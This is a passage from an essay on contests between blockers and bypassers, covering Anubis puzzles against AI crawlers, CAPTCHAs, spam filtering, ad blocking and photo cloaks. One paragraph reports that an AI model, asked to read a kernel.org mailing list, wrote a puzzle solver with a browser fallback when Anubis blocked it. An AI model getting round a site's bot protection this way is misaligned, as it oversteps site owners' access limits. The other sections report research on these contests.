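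Crawlers have also begun solving the puzzle. Kernel.org first required four zeros, then five, but Ryabitsev-Prime found bots solving five as well and wrote that at six the site was usable "only to extremely patient people". Pinggy reports that about 33% of requests now come from clients that solve the puzzle, while people make only about 2% of all requests. On those figures, more than nine in ten of the requests that get past Anubis come from bots.

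Both sets of reports make sense if Anubis mainly requires a one-time fix to the crawler. A simple crawler downloads pages without running any JavaScript, so it fails however easy the puzzle is. Its operator can fix this once by adding a solver or a real browser, and after that each page takes almost no extra work. The computation can hardly explain why two-thirds of requests fail, since native code solves the puzzle in about a millisecond. Making the puzzle sixteen times harder also didn't get rid of the crawlers that could already solve it. Some of the burden may still recur, because running a full browser uses a lot of memory. Site owners could separate the one-time burden from the recurring one by varying the difficulty at random and counting the crawlers that come back.

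The crawlers' wastefulness also suggests that their operators give individual sites little thought. Anyone can copy the whole history of Linux with a single standard command. According to Ryabitsev's figures in the It's FOSS article *AI Crawlers Are Bleeding The Linux Kernel Repo's Compute Power*, serving one such copy takes about 200 seconds of processor time, while serving the same 1.48 million code changes as separate web pages takes 280 hours. That is about 0.7 seconds per page, roughly 500 times as long as a native solver needs for a puzzle with four zeros. Even if the crawler had to solve a fresh puzzle for every page, it would use far less processor time than the site.

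The one-time work of writing a solver is now shrinking too. When Anubis blocked an AI model that Zakaria had asked to read a discussion on a kernel.org mailing list, the model wrote a program that solves the puzzle and opens a real browser if that fails. semiquaver made the iPhone solver in about ten minutes with AI help. Ormandy argues that the cost of solving the puzzles is negligible for an AI company with a cloud budget of tens of millions of dollars a month. That is true, but the cost is also negligible for one person with a free cloud machine, so money does not explain who gets past Anubis.

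The requirement to run JavaScript also shuts out some people. Zakaria lists users of text-only browsers, screen readers and programs that collect news feeds. Ormandy was blocked when he tried to read kernel.org without a desktop browser.

A better puzzle could narrow the gap between fast and slow machines. Iaso's *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis* describes an optional puzzle that needs a lot of memory as well as processing. Memory speeds differ less between machines than processing speeds do, so Laurie and Clayton could assume only a fourfold gap. With that gap, the puzzle would deter crawlers if people were willing to bear a little more than four times what a page is worth to the crawler. It is hard to say whether they would, because nobody knows what one page is worth to a developer. In the discussion that semiquaver started, another commenter estimated that training a model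 on a page costs 100 to 1,000 times as much as solving an Anubis puzzle. If so, the puzzle will not deter a developer that thinks a page is worth training on.

### CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs were supposed to get around unequal computing resources by setting a task that no amount of computing power could solve. Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and colleagues formally proposed the idea in *CAPTCHA* (2003), defining a CAPTCHA as a program that generates and grades tests that most people can pass but current computer programs cannot. They also argued that a broken CAPTCHA would still be useful, because breaking it would mean solving a hard problem in AI.

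Website CAPTCHAs mostly used distorted letters and digits. In the same year, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik showed that their software could read one such test, used by the web portal Yahoo, 92% of the time. Designers added clutter and distortion, and researchers improved their software. In 2014, Google, which supplied the widely used reCAPTCHA, reported that its software could read reCAPTCHA's hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy.

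Bypassers could pay people to solve CAPTCHAs instead of waiting for better software. In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Marti Motoyama, Kirill Levchenko and colleagues studied services that sent CAPTCHAs to workers in low-wage countries and returned the answers within seconds. The services charged $1 to $20 per thousand CAPTCHAs, and some workers earned as little as 50 cents per thousand. Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a website should judge a CAPTCHA by comparing the price of a solution with the value of what it protects.

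At $1 per thousand, solving one CAPTCHA costs a tenth of a cent. That is 20 times what Laurie and Clayton thought advertisers paid for a spam message, so a CAPTCHA on every email would have made most spam unprofitable. But websites generally require a CAPTCHA to create an account, and a spammer can send many messages from one account. A ticket reseller who expects to make $20 on a seat can ignore a tenth of a cent.

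Each CAPTCHA costs a legitimate user far more than it costs an attacker. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Andrew Searles, Yoshimichi Nakatsuka and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared the results with published software attacks. People took 9 to 15 seconds to read distorted text and got it right 50% to 84% of the time, while software took less than a second and was right 99.8% of the time. On reCAPTCHA's picture grids, people took 15 to 26 seconds with 81% accuracy, and software took 17.5 seconds with 85%. If a visitor's time is worth $20 an hour, ten seconds costs about 5.6 cents, more than 50 times what a solving service charged in 2010. This gap, created by hired human solvers, is of the same order as the proof-of-work gap between a browser and native code.

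In newer puzzles, visitors rotate objects, drag pieces into place or count things in a picture. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Yaxin Luo, Zhaoyi Li and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 225 puzzles of 20 modern types. People solved 93% and the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40%. Much stronger models have since replaced o3, so today's agents can probably solve considerably more. Even 40% may be enough for a bot, since it can request another puzzle after each failure unless the site limits attempts.

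Google was one of the richest blockers in any of these contests and could pay for as many new puzzles as it wanted. Small solving services still sold answers, because hired people can solve any CAPTCHA that ordinary people can. Google also helped pay for the image-recognition software that made its own text puzzles obsolete.

### From ability to identity

As software improves, harder tests require more effort from people but little more from bots, so p/b keeps rising. Google responded in 2014 by replacing the puzzle with a checkbox for most visitors and using other signs to identify bots. In 2018 it released a version that requires no puzzle and gives the website a score between 0 and 1 for each visitor, based on things such as their behaviour on the site. The website therefore no longer has to find a task that only people can do.

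Anubis is moving the same way. Its suspicion points apply Gardner-Stephen's idea of requiring more work from suspicious senders. This depends on recognising crawlers before they have the page. Ryabitsev can often identify a scraper from the pattern of its page requests, but only after it has left. He has also said he would have to examine how each visitor's software sets up an encrypted connection, which varies between programs. Zakaria's solver already copies the way Chrome does it.

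Signals like these are easy to imitate or replace, and a crawler with millions of home internet addresses loses nothing when a site blocks one. Logins are harder to replace, especially if an administrator approves them, and so are the verified identities that some sites now ask crawlers to prove cryptographically. According to Pinggy, kernel.org plans to keep its data open but to put the pages that take the most computing to serve behind a login or a formal request for a bulk download. Someone who abused a login would have to get another, which could be a far greater burden than a second of computing, while an honest user would need to register only once.

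## Pooled data and payment bottlenecks: spam filtering

An email provider cannot require strangers to register before they write to its users, because email is largely meant to let anyone write to anyone. Since proof-of-work for email never caught on, providers had to judge each message after it arrived. Providers are the blockers in this contest, and spammers are the bypassers. In the 1990s the blockers were thousands of universities, companies and internet providers, each with its own mail server. Today a few firms such as Google and Microsoft handle much of the world's mail, while spammers are still numerous and still have low costs.

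### Contained but not ended

Very little spam now reaches readers, but spammers still send huge amounts of it. The security company Kaspersky estimated that spam made up about 45% of the world's email in 2025, compared with about 82% in 2010. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If half of a provider's incoming mail is spam and the provider blocks 99.9% of it, about one in a thousand messages in the inbox is spam. But Google can count only the spam that it or its users recognise, so the true share blocked may be lower.

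*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) provides an outside, though old, measurement of spam filtering. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent spam, and added their own test accounts to its mailing lists. About one in 15,000 of the pharmacy advertisements Storm sent to those accounts reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail.

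### Filters that count words

Early filters relied on handwritten rules, which spammers could read and avoid. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham popularised a different method in his essay *A Plan for Spam*. A Bayesian filter learns from examples how much more often each word appears in spam than in genuine mail. If π is the share of incoming mail that is spam, and r₁ to rₙ are those ratios for the words in a message, then

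odds that the message is spam = π/(1 − π) × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ.

Suppose a user has saved 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 genuine ones, with these invented counts:

| Word | Spam messages containing it | Genuine messages containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 80 | 2 | 40 |
| free | 300 | 60 | 5 |
| meeting | 5 | 100 | 1/20 |
| draft | 4 | 80 | 1/20 |

Suppose half of all mail is spam, and "free" is 5 times as common in spam as in other mail and "pills" 40 times as common. The odds that a message containing both words is spam are then 1 × 5 × 40, or 200 to 1, a probability of 99.5%. This calculation wrongly assumes that words occur independently, so its probabilities are often too extreme, but it still sorts mail well. Graham trained his filter on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and reported that it missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate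 mail. He was one person working with his own mail, so a good filter did not at first require a large budget.

The spammer's simplest response is to add innocent words. With "meeting" and "draft" in the message, the odds fall to 200 × 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 to 2, and the probability drops to 33%. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek tested this in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) and found that adding 150 words or fewer could get half of the blocked spam past a filter. Retraining on the new spam helps, because the added words then stop looking innocent. Spammers also misspelled words and put their text into pictures, where a filter that counts words can't read it. By 2008 Storm was building every message from a template and filling in subject lines and other details from lists, so that no two copies were the same. A spammer has to write such software only once to use it on every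 message.

### What the large providers could see

Spammers can easily vary a message's wording, but they can't as easily change the record of the computer that sends it. Providers therefore began to score senders by what they had sent before, which works much better for large providers. Suppose a spammer sends 10 million messages to a random selection of the world's billion mailboxes. A provider with 300 million mailboxes receives 3 million copies. If one recipient in 1,000 reports the message, the provider has about 30 reports after the first 1% of the campaign and can block most of the rest. A server with 100 mailboxes receives about one copy and has no earlier reports to judge it by, however much money its owner has.

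Small servers can get some of this advantage by sharing data. Kanich and colleagues tracked the Composite Blocking List, a shared list of 4 to 6 million internet addresses that had sent mail to spamtraps (mailboxes set up only to attract spam). Of 40,864 Storm machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point. Most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders, and half of the others were listed within 90 minutes. Deliveries to most mail domains fell after a machine was listed, although part of the fall may be due to filters that had learned to recognise the messages. Many small domains seemed to have no effective protection, even though such a list was available.

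Providers also needed to know who a sender was. Three standards, called SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let the owner of a domain name publish which servers may send its mail, sign each message cryptographically, and tell receivers what to do when a message fails the checks. A spammer can pass all three with his own domain, so passing them does not show that a sender is honest. But they stop spammers from using a bank's domain, and they let providers attach a reputation to a domain instead of a machine that a spammer can replace. Since February 2024 Google has required all three from anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses, and has told those senders to keep reported spam below 0.3%. Senders could ignore such rules from a small provider.

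The advantages that money bought are hard to separate from those that came with the traffic. Money paid for engineers and computers, and also for some of the traffic, since Google attracted users in 2004 with a gigabyte of free storage. In a 2012 draft of *The Economics of Spam*, the economists Reiley and Rao concluded that economies of scale in spam prevention had helped to concentrate email in a few companies. In the Storm experiment, about one pharmacy message in 760 got through the commercial filter at the researchers' own department, roughly 19 times the rate at Gmail. However, the department had set its filter to be slightly permissive, and Kanich and colleagues warn against ranking services on a single campaign. The example of the server with 100 mailboxes is a better guide, because its operator could buy a subscription to a shared list but not the traffic itself.

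### The cost to small senders

The same methods also harm honest people who send little mail. A new server has no reputation, and a provider that receives three messages a day from it has almost nothing to judge it by. If the server rents its address from a cheap hosting company, spammers may have used neighbouring addresses, and some providers block the whole range. Carlos Fenollosa, a software engineer, gave up his own mail server in 2022 after running it for 23 years. He published an essay blaming the large providers, which he said rejected or hid mail from small servers even when their owners did everything correctly. He called the result an oligopoly.

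His essay is one man's account, and the providers have some reason for their suspicion, since spammers do rent cheap servers. But the incentives he describes are real. When a provider wrongly blocks a small server's message, the sender loses a reader and the recipient may never learn that anybody wrote, while the provider loses almost nothing. Senders usually respond by moving to a large provider or paying a commercial mailing service, which adds to the concentration. If spam filtering is a victory for the blockers, it is mainly a victory for the large ones, because the universities and hobbyists who once ran their own servers have mostly handed the job to somebody else.

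### What a spam message earns

Storm's machines fetched their orders through relays, and Kanich and colleagues ran eight of these relays. They changed the links in orders passing through them to point to a copy of the pharmacy site they had built. The copy let visitors fill a shopping cart but returned an error when they tried to check out, and the researchers counted each attempt as a sale. Storm sent no more spam than it would have without the experiment.

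| Stage of the pharmacy campaign, over 26 days | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages that Storm's machines were told to send | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| People who visited the site | 10,522 |
| People who tried to buy | 28 |

The 28 orders were worth $2,731.88, or about $7.86 per million messages. A fee of a thousandth of a cent per message would have exceeded that, but email has no way to collect one. Hiring someone else's botnet reportedly cost a little under $80 per million messages at the time, so this campaign would have cost over $25,000. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators were sending the advertisements for themselves. They estimated that they saw about 1.5% of the network, which would put the whole campaign's revenue at about $7,000 a day, and at $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously. About half of that would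 have gone to the pharmacy. They stress that the estimate rests on 28 attempted purchases in a single campaign.

These figures help explain why better filtering did not end spam. If filters halve the number of messages that reach readers, a botnet's owner can send twice as many at almost no extra cost. The owner's main expense is fixed, and Kanich and colleagues guess that it was the pay of two or three good programmers. Filtering can still make the business unprofitable, but only if it keeps sales below that fixed cost even when the botnet sends as many messages as it can.

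*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million worldwide. That is $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue, and the worldwide ratio must be higher because the harm estimate covers only the United States. With stakes of 100 to 1, Tullock's formula with m = 1 would give the spammer about a 1% chance of success. That rate would be very good for someone who sends millions of messages a day, though close to hopeless for someone who tries only once.

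### Three banks

A spammer selling pills needs a domain name, a web server, a supplier and a way to take payment, as well as email. Several of the same researchers looked for a bottleneck among these, meaning a service that many bypassers depend on and that a few firms or courts can cut off. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and visited the sites behind them. They grouped the sites that sold drugs, replica luxury goods and pirated software by sales organisation, then placed more than 100 orders with Visa cards and traced which banks received the money.

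| What the seller needs | How concentrated it was | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One Russian registrar held almost 40% of the advertised domains | Under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web server | One Romanian company hosted just over 10% of the servers | From about $30 a month, on demand |
| Bank account for card payments | Three banks handled more than 95% of the advertised goods | Days or weeks, with set-up fees |

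The 95% figure depends on each organisation using the same bank for all its sites, which the test orders confirmed with two exceptions. Thousands of banks exist, but few knowingly accept such sellers, and only Visa and MasterCard reach most Western customers. When Levchenko and colleagues repeated their orders over the next four months, many sellers had changed banks, but only one new bank had appeared. They proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to blacklisted banks. A few test purchases could be enough to update the blacklist faster than sellers could open accounts.

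Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing the accounts at these banks would not end spam, because a significant part of it sells nothing directly. It also reported that the Norwegian parent of one of the banks had already dropped the customer involved.

### When the payments stopped

Card companies and brand owners targeted the sellers' accounts more than the banks themselves. Visa tightened its rules and raised its fines in June 2011. A drug or software company could now buy a counterfeit of its own product online, identify the bank from the payment and complain to the card network, which would press the bank to close the account. According to Krebs on Security (2012), the researchers passed their test results to an anti-counterfeiting association, and several brand owners used them to complain to Visa.

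In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales organisations for two years and recorded what happened after each payment account stopped being used. Nearly every account that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The table compares the next orders after those closures with the next orders after accounts closed without a complaint.

| Next order after an account closed | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
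|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a new bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints pushed drug sellers to new banks but did not make them more likely to stop taking orders. Software sellers stopped twice as often after a complaint, although the sample was small, at 16 accounts. One large software maker had pursued all of the software organisations together and attacked each new account as it appeared, so banks had no reason to take them on. Messages among the sellers support these findings. One organisation told its affiliates in November 2011 that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum user wrote in Russian that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for pirated software.

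A blocked message costs a spammer almost nothing to replace, whereas a closed payment account can cost weeks of sales. The bank may also keep money it has held back as security, commonly 10% of revenue for three to six months. McCoy and colleagues put a seller's loss at more than $1 million in many cases, against a few tens of dollars for the test purchase that caused it. Test purchases also produce few false alarms, because each one identifies the account that took the money.

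Sellers responded by screening their customers to block investigators' test orders. This reversed the usual roles, and the sellers now had to worry about turning away genuine buyers. Fourteen drug programs telephoned customers to confirm orders. Another asked new customers for photo identification, and one of its affiliates complained that only about 10% of his orders still went through. McCoy reports in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* that illicit payment processors later began pooling data too, by sharing blacklists of suspected investigators.

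Some sellers found easier ways around the complaints. Only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse, so two programs selling software stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept their banks. Drug sellers disguised their business, and by mid-2012 about 70% of pharmacy payments carried a false category, up from roughly 10% in 2010. Some sellers tried PayPal, Bitcoin or bank transfers, but this failed for the software sellers.

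A university group found the bottleneck using prepaid cards, so finding it did not take much money. Acting on it required legal power, which belonged to large brand owners and two card networks. Ordinary email users had no right to complain to Visa. It is also unclear how much of the later fall in spam's share of email came from pressure on payments, because Microsoft and American authorities shut down Rustock, one of the largest spam botnets, in March 2011.

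### Spam written by AI

Spammers have adopted AI writing tools quickly. Barracuda, which sells mail filters, and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago estimated that AI wrote 51% of the spam Barracuda detected in April 2025. The figure relies on software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and it excludes any spam Barracuda missed. The share was only 14% for messages that impersonate a manager or supplier to obtain a payment.

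AI writing has not obviously helped bulk spammers. Kaspersky put spam's share of email at about 46% in 2023, 47% in 2024 and 45% in 2025, as AI writing went from a novelty to the norm. Those figures measure how much spam is sent, not how much gets through, but there are reasons to expect AI's effect on the latter to be modest. The Storm botnet could already vary its wording in 2008. Fluent text may get past a filter that counts words more reliably than adding words does, but it does not give the spammer a sending machine with a good history, an established domain or a bank account.

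Personal messages are a more serious problem for the large providers, because pooling works only when many people receive something similar. If a message is written for one person and sent once, nobody else can report it. Writing such messages used to take a person's time, so criminals kept them for valuable targets. In a 2024 experiment with 101 people, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues found that 54% of recipients clicked a link in fully automated AI phishing messages, personalised to each recipient. Messages written by human experts had the same click rate, while generic phishing messages had a rate of 12%. The experiment did not test how well the messages would get past a filter.

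AI also helps with collecting email addresses. Many academics disguise theirs on their homepages, for instance by writing "[at]" for the @ sign. Huang, Li and Liu (2026), in *Beyond "[at]"*, examined the pages of 17,712 computer scientists and estimated that a program searching for ordinary addresses would find 52% of them. Converting common substitutions raises that to 75%, and running the page's code, as a browser would, raises it to 94%. An AI agent that followed links recovered an address for half of the homepages where simple rules and language models had found none.

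Providers can use language models too, but they have to check genuine mail as well as spam, whereas spammers pay only for the messages they write. Providers can limit this expense by running cheap checks first and sending only doubtful messages to a model. Huang and colleagues set up their address collector this way, and its simple rules ran about 20 times faster than its language models.

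## Control of the user's device: ad blocking

Large email providers filter spam on their own servers, where spammers cannot interfere. Ad blockers have a similar advantage because they run on the user's computer. Here the blockers are users and developers of blocking tools, and the bypassers are publishers and advertising companies, including some of the richest firms in the world. The blockers rely heavily on lists that volunteers maintain, yet about 31.5% of internet users worldwide use an ad blocker, according to a figure cited in *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), a study of blocking tools in Google's Chrome browser.

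### Filter lists and the volunteers behind them

When a browser opens a web page, it sends separate requests for the pictures, ads and scripts (small programs that run inside the page). An ad blocker is usually an extension, a program the user adds to the browser. It checks these requests against a filter list, a set of rules describing known ads. The best-known list is EasyList. Some of its rules cancel requests, such as any whose address contains ".com/doubleclick/". Others hide part of a page after it loads, such as a block named "FooterLogos" on Liverpool Football Club's website (Storey, Reisman and colleagues, *The Future of Ad Blocking*, 2017).

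Anybody can propose a change to EasyList, but a small group does most of the work. In 2015 its editors made about 8,000 changes, adding some 21,600 rules and removing 10,000. Twelve people had each made more than 1,000 changes over the project's history. Browsers download new versions automatically, so one volunteer's rule soon reaches every subscriber. Adblock Plus, which uses the list, had about 100 million users by the late 2010s, according to *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026), a history of software that acts on users' behalf. Free-riding matters much less here than it did for the artists' common fund, because one enthusiast can remove an ad for millions of people in a few minutes.

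Volunteer maintenance of filter lists has its own problems. Gamba and colleagues cite research showing that about 90% of EasyList's request-blocking rules went unused in typical browsing, and that false positives could last for weeks or months. A single edit can also have wide effects. In *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy*, Geerling suspects that one change to EasyList caused view counts to fall in 2025 for some channels with technically minded audiences.

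### How publishers respond

A publisher can defeat a filter rule by moving an ad to a new address or renaming the block that contains it. Facebook did this on a large scale in August 2016, when it made the code of its ads look like the code of ordinary posts. Volunteers found a remaining difference within days, and Facebook removed it. When Storey and colleagues wrote in 2017, Adblock Plus still could not block ads in Facebook's main feed. They report that the change contributed to a 22% rise in the company's desktop advertising revenue, worth about $1 billion a year.

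Publishers also use anti-blocking scripts, which try to detect the blocker. A common type adds a fake ad as bait and checks whether it disappears. If it does, the site can refuse to show the article or ask the reader to turn off the blocker. Gamba and colleagues cite studies that found specialist firms' detection tools on roughly 6–7% of high-traffic sites. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) cites a figure of 30% for the 10,000 most visited sites. Differences in what the studies counted may explain part of the gap.

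List editors add rules that disable scripts for detecting ad blockers, but the work grows with the number of scripts. In early 2017, Storey and colleagues examined 50 sites that tried to detect blockers and found 40 different implementations. They could disable the detection on all 50 by searching for characteristic pieces of code and changing them, but someone had to study each site's code first.

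Detecting an ad blocker does not always help a publisher, because the reader can go elsewhere. Gamba and colleagues describe field experiments at Forbes in which refusing access to blocker users reduced engagement, especially among less loyal readers. Offering blocker users less intrusive ads kept more of the audience and gradually persuaded some to allow ads.

Since 2011 Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, has let through ads that meet its standards for size, placement and labelling, and has charged larger advertisers for this. Publishers and advertisers sued in Germany, but the courts upheld both the blocking and the fees. Raymond Hill, who develops the rival extension uBlock Origin, rejected Eyeo's compromise and lets users choose their own filter lists.

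### Why the user might win in the end

Storey and colleagues argued that users had good reason for optimism, although many people expected the contest to escalate forever or to favour publishers. Their argument started from the fact that the page runs on the user's machine. Once a publisher has sent the page, the browser controls what appears, and the user can change the browser.

The user's software has higher privileges than the page's scripts. An extension can read and change a page, but the page's scripts cannot do the same to the extension. If a script checks whether its bait is still visible, the extension can intercept the check and return a false result. Storey and colleagues built a blocker that altered 40 of the browser functions that scripts use to inspect a page, and it went undetected on all 50 test sites. It had to download the ads and cover them up, because a publisher's server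 can detect a missing request.

The last premise is that American and European legal rules require ads to be recognisable as ads, so a publisher cannot disguise them completely. Storey and colleagues proposed perceptual ad blocking, in which software looks for what a person would see, such as the word "Sponsored" or the AdChoices icon that marks many targeted ads. Their program found 208 of 212 AdChoices ads on a sample of news sites and raised 3 false alarms. But 37 of the 173 ads in another sample had no disclosure.

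They combined these premises in a model with four states:

| State of the page | Who is ahead | What the other side can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ads are visible | Publisher | Install or improve a blocker |
| The blocker hides ads undetected | User | Disguise the ads, or detect the blocker |
| The publisher detects the blocker | Publisher | Hide the blocker, or disable the detection script |
| The blocker disables both the ads and the detection script | User | Disguise the detection script |

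In the last state, the publisher can disguise its script again but cannot disable the extension, because the extension has higher privileges. The contest therefore consists of three smaller ones, over disguising ads, hiding the blocker and disguising the detection script. Storey and colleagues thought users had the best prospects in the contest over hiding the blocker.

### Ads that people recognise and software does not

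Tramèr and colleagues replied that the law makes ads recognisable to people, not to software. They tested seven visual ad detectors and fooled all of them, with a 100% success rate, by making tiny changes to images like those used in cloaks. For detectors that examine a screenshot of the whole page, they found a single pattern that an ad network could add to nearly any ad on nearly any site to evade detection. The network would need to find such a pattern only once for each version of a detector.

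Control of the device does not help much against this attack, because publishers can download the blocker, study its detector and test changes for as long as they like, while the blocker has to judge each page almost instantly. The attack can also cause false alarms. In one demonstration, a user posted an altered image on Facebook that made the blocker hide another user's legitimate post.

This undermines the claim that perceptual blockers would end the arms race, but it does not show that publishers would win. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the detectors and left the user's higher privileges intact, so a blocker that identifies an ad in some other way can still hide it. A volunteer who recognises an ad by eye can write a rule for it, although that may not be enough against a publisher with Facebook's resources.

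### When an advertising company writes the browser

The premise that the browser serves the user is more vulnerable. Storey and colleagues acknowledged that browser makers funded by advertising might be unsympathetic to ad blockers, but expected other browser makers to support them. Google sells advertising, owns YouTube and makes Chrome, the most popular browser. It also runs the store where people get Chrome extensions.

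In 2018, Google announced Manifest V3, a new set of requirements for browser extensions. Under the previous version, V2, an extension could run its own code on every request to decide whether to cancel it. Under V3, an extension gives the browser a list of rules in advance, and the browser applies them. V3 guarantees each extension only 30,000 rules, though extensions can use more from a shared pool of 330,000. It also lets the browser shut down an extension's background program when the program is idle. Ad blockers can still hide parts of a page after it loads.

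Google's stated reasons for Manifest V3 were security, privacy and speed. Extensions that can read every request can steal data, and some have. *Manifest V3 Unveiled* (2024) found that the change removed functions that malicious extensions had used, but also demonstrated that such extensions could adapt. Google raised the limits on filtering rules after ad-blocker developers complained, and its *Resuming the transition to Manifest V3* quotes the technology chief of AdGuard, an ad-blocking company, saying that blockers would be able to cope. This evidence does not establish whether protecting advertising revenue was also a motive.

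*Privacy vs. Profit* directly compared the V2 and V3 versions of four popular blockers on 114 websites, loading each site ten times with each version. On average, the V3 versions blocked 0.04 fewer ads and 1.62 more trackers (scripts that follow people from site to site) per site, and neither difference was statistically significant. Blank spaces where ads had been were more common under V3. However, the study excluded sites that tried to stop ad blockers, and its method may have missed video ads, so it provides little evidence about sites like YouTube, where blockers need frequent changes to keep up. The V3 version of uBlock Origin gets new filter rules only when the extension itself updates through Google's store.

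Google switched off V2 extensions for all ordinary Chrome users in July 2025 and removed the last of them from its store on August 31, 2026, according to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*. Between those dates, it began removing the hidden settings that people had used to keep them running (Gangwar, 2026, *Chrome users are losing their best ad-blocker*). In August 2024, about 34 million Chrome users had the full uBlock Origin and about 300,000 had its V3 version. Firefox still supports the full version, and Brave, a browser built on Google's open-source code, now hosts it on its own servers (Keverenge, 2026, *Chrome's ad-blocking champion gets one last update before the curtain falls*). People can therefore avoid Google's change for free, but only by switching browsers.

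### YouTube

In 2023 YouTube began warning people with ad blockers that they were breaking its terms of service, and it stopped some of them from watching. The developers of ad blockers responded with new rules, and YouTube kept changing its methods.

YouTube later began delaying videos when a browser skips the ad. Its server tells the video player to wait for about 80% of the ad's length, according to iter.ca's *yt adblock*. Blocking a 15-second ad therefore saves only three seconds, although the viewer avoids the ad. The delay works like the tolls that websites impose on crawlers. At ten such ads a day, a viewer would wait an hour a month, which might persuade some people to pay for a subscription. But Gadget Hacks reports that uBlock Origin and Brave have added a rule against the delay to their default lists.

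YouTube has also experimented with inserting ads into the video stream on its own servers. The browser then receives the ad and the video together, so a blocker has no separate ad request to cancel. A blocker could still try to recognise the ad and skip it, but the server could withhold the rest of the video until the ad's time had passed. The blocker could then only show a blank screen in the meantime, because controlling the device lets users hide what they have received but not force a server to send anything.

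As of November 2026, YouTube's help page warned that the service may stop playback for people who keep blocking ads rather than allowing them or subscribing, according to Adblock (2026), a Swedish site. Premium Lite, a subscription with fewer ads, costs 99 kronor a month in Sweden. Yet Gizchina's *This Browser Now Blocks YouTube Ads for Free* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the search company DuckDuckGo began blocking YouTube ads by default in its own browser, using uBlock Origin's lists. Gadget Hacks judges that a technically skilled person with Firefox and uBlock Origin can still get around YouTube's measures, with some trouble, and that YouTube is mainly targeting people who installed a blocker once and forgot about it. If so, YouTube can succeed commercially without stopping the most determined users. It can also risk annoying people more than Forbes can, because many of its videos are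 not available anywhere else.

### Spending within the rules and changing them

A side can use its resources to compete within the existing rules of a contest or to change those rules. Facebook worked within them when it paid engineers to disguise ads, and the volunteers could respond to each disguise with the same tools as before. Google changed them when it altered what extensions can do. Gamba and colleagues point out that Google banned no ad blocker and invalidated no filtering rule, but limited every blocking extension in Chrome at once.

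In Tullock's model, a rule change that makes the volunteers' effort a quarter as effective helps the funded side as much as quadrupling the effort it gets per dollar. In an otherwise even contest, the funded side's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%. If the prize is worth $100 to each side, each side's spending also falls from $25 to $16, so the change pays off for the funded side if it costs little to make. These figures are invented, and the V3 study suggests that blockers lost very little effectiveness on ordinary websites.

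A rich company does not automatically have the power to change the rules. Facebook was very rich in 2016, but it had no major browser and had to work within other companies' rules. The German publishers tried to change the rules in court and lost. Google could redesign extensions because it already controlled the browser, although its advertising income had helped pay to build Chrome and give it away. This power also depends on how hard it is to switch browsers. If switching took no effort, a rule that most users disliked would mainly drive them to a competitor.

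Suppose artists had no more money than they do now but controlled the software that trains image generators. They could make it check whether each picture's artist had agreed to its use and skip the picture if not. They would not need cloaks, and if a developer found a way to trick the check, the artists could fix the flaw in the next update.

A large developer could escape the artists' control by writing its own training software. Someone who copies artists' styles on a home computer usually depends on tools that other people wrote, and might have no easy alternative. In this imagined contest, the artists' control would therefore work better against poor bypassers than against rich ones. To hold back a large developer, artists would need to control something it could not easily replace, such as its chips, or keep the pictures on their own servers, as developers do with their hosted models.

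## Who has to commit first: protective changes to photos and artworks

An artist who posts a picture online loses control of every copy others download. A cloak is an attempt to keep some control by changing the picture itself to protect it. Here the blockers are people who post photos or artworks, and the bypassers are developers and individual imitators. Developers are much richer than most of the people whose pictures they collect. But Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued in 2021 that cloaks on photos of faces would fail for a different reason: the person posting the photo has to commit first.

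### Cloaks for faces

Some companies collect people's photos from the web, build facial recognition systems with them, and sell access to police forces or private individuals. In July 2020 the Chicago laboratory that later made Glaze released Fawkes, a free program that alters photos to hinder facial recognition before their owner posts them. People had downloaded it 500,000 times by April 2021. Another academic group launched a similar tool, LowKey, as a website in January 2021.

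A typical recognition system has a feature extractor, g, like the one in an image generator. To identify the person in a new photo x, the system finds the stored photo x′ that minimizes the distance ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ and returns the name attached to it. Fawkes and LowKey alter the photos a person posts so that their features lie far from those of her real face. An ordinary photo of her, perhaps from a security camera, should then match somebody else. Like style cloaks, both rely on changes designed using publicly available models also working on the company's own.

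### Why there may be no arms race

The argument of Radiya-Dixit and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Once somebody has copied a posted photo, the person who posted it cannot change the copy.
2. The trainer, meaning whoever builds the recognition system, chooses a training method after copying the photo, and can choose again whenever a better method appears.
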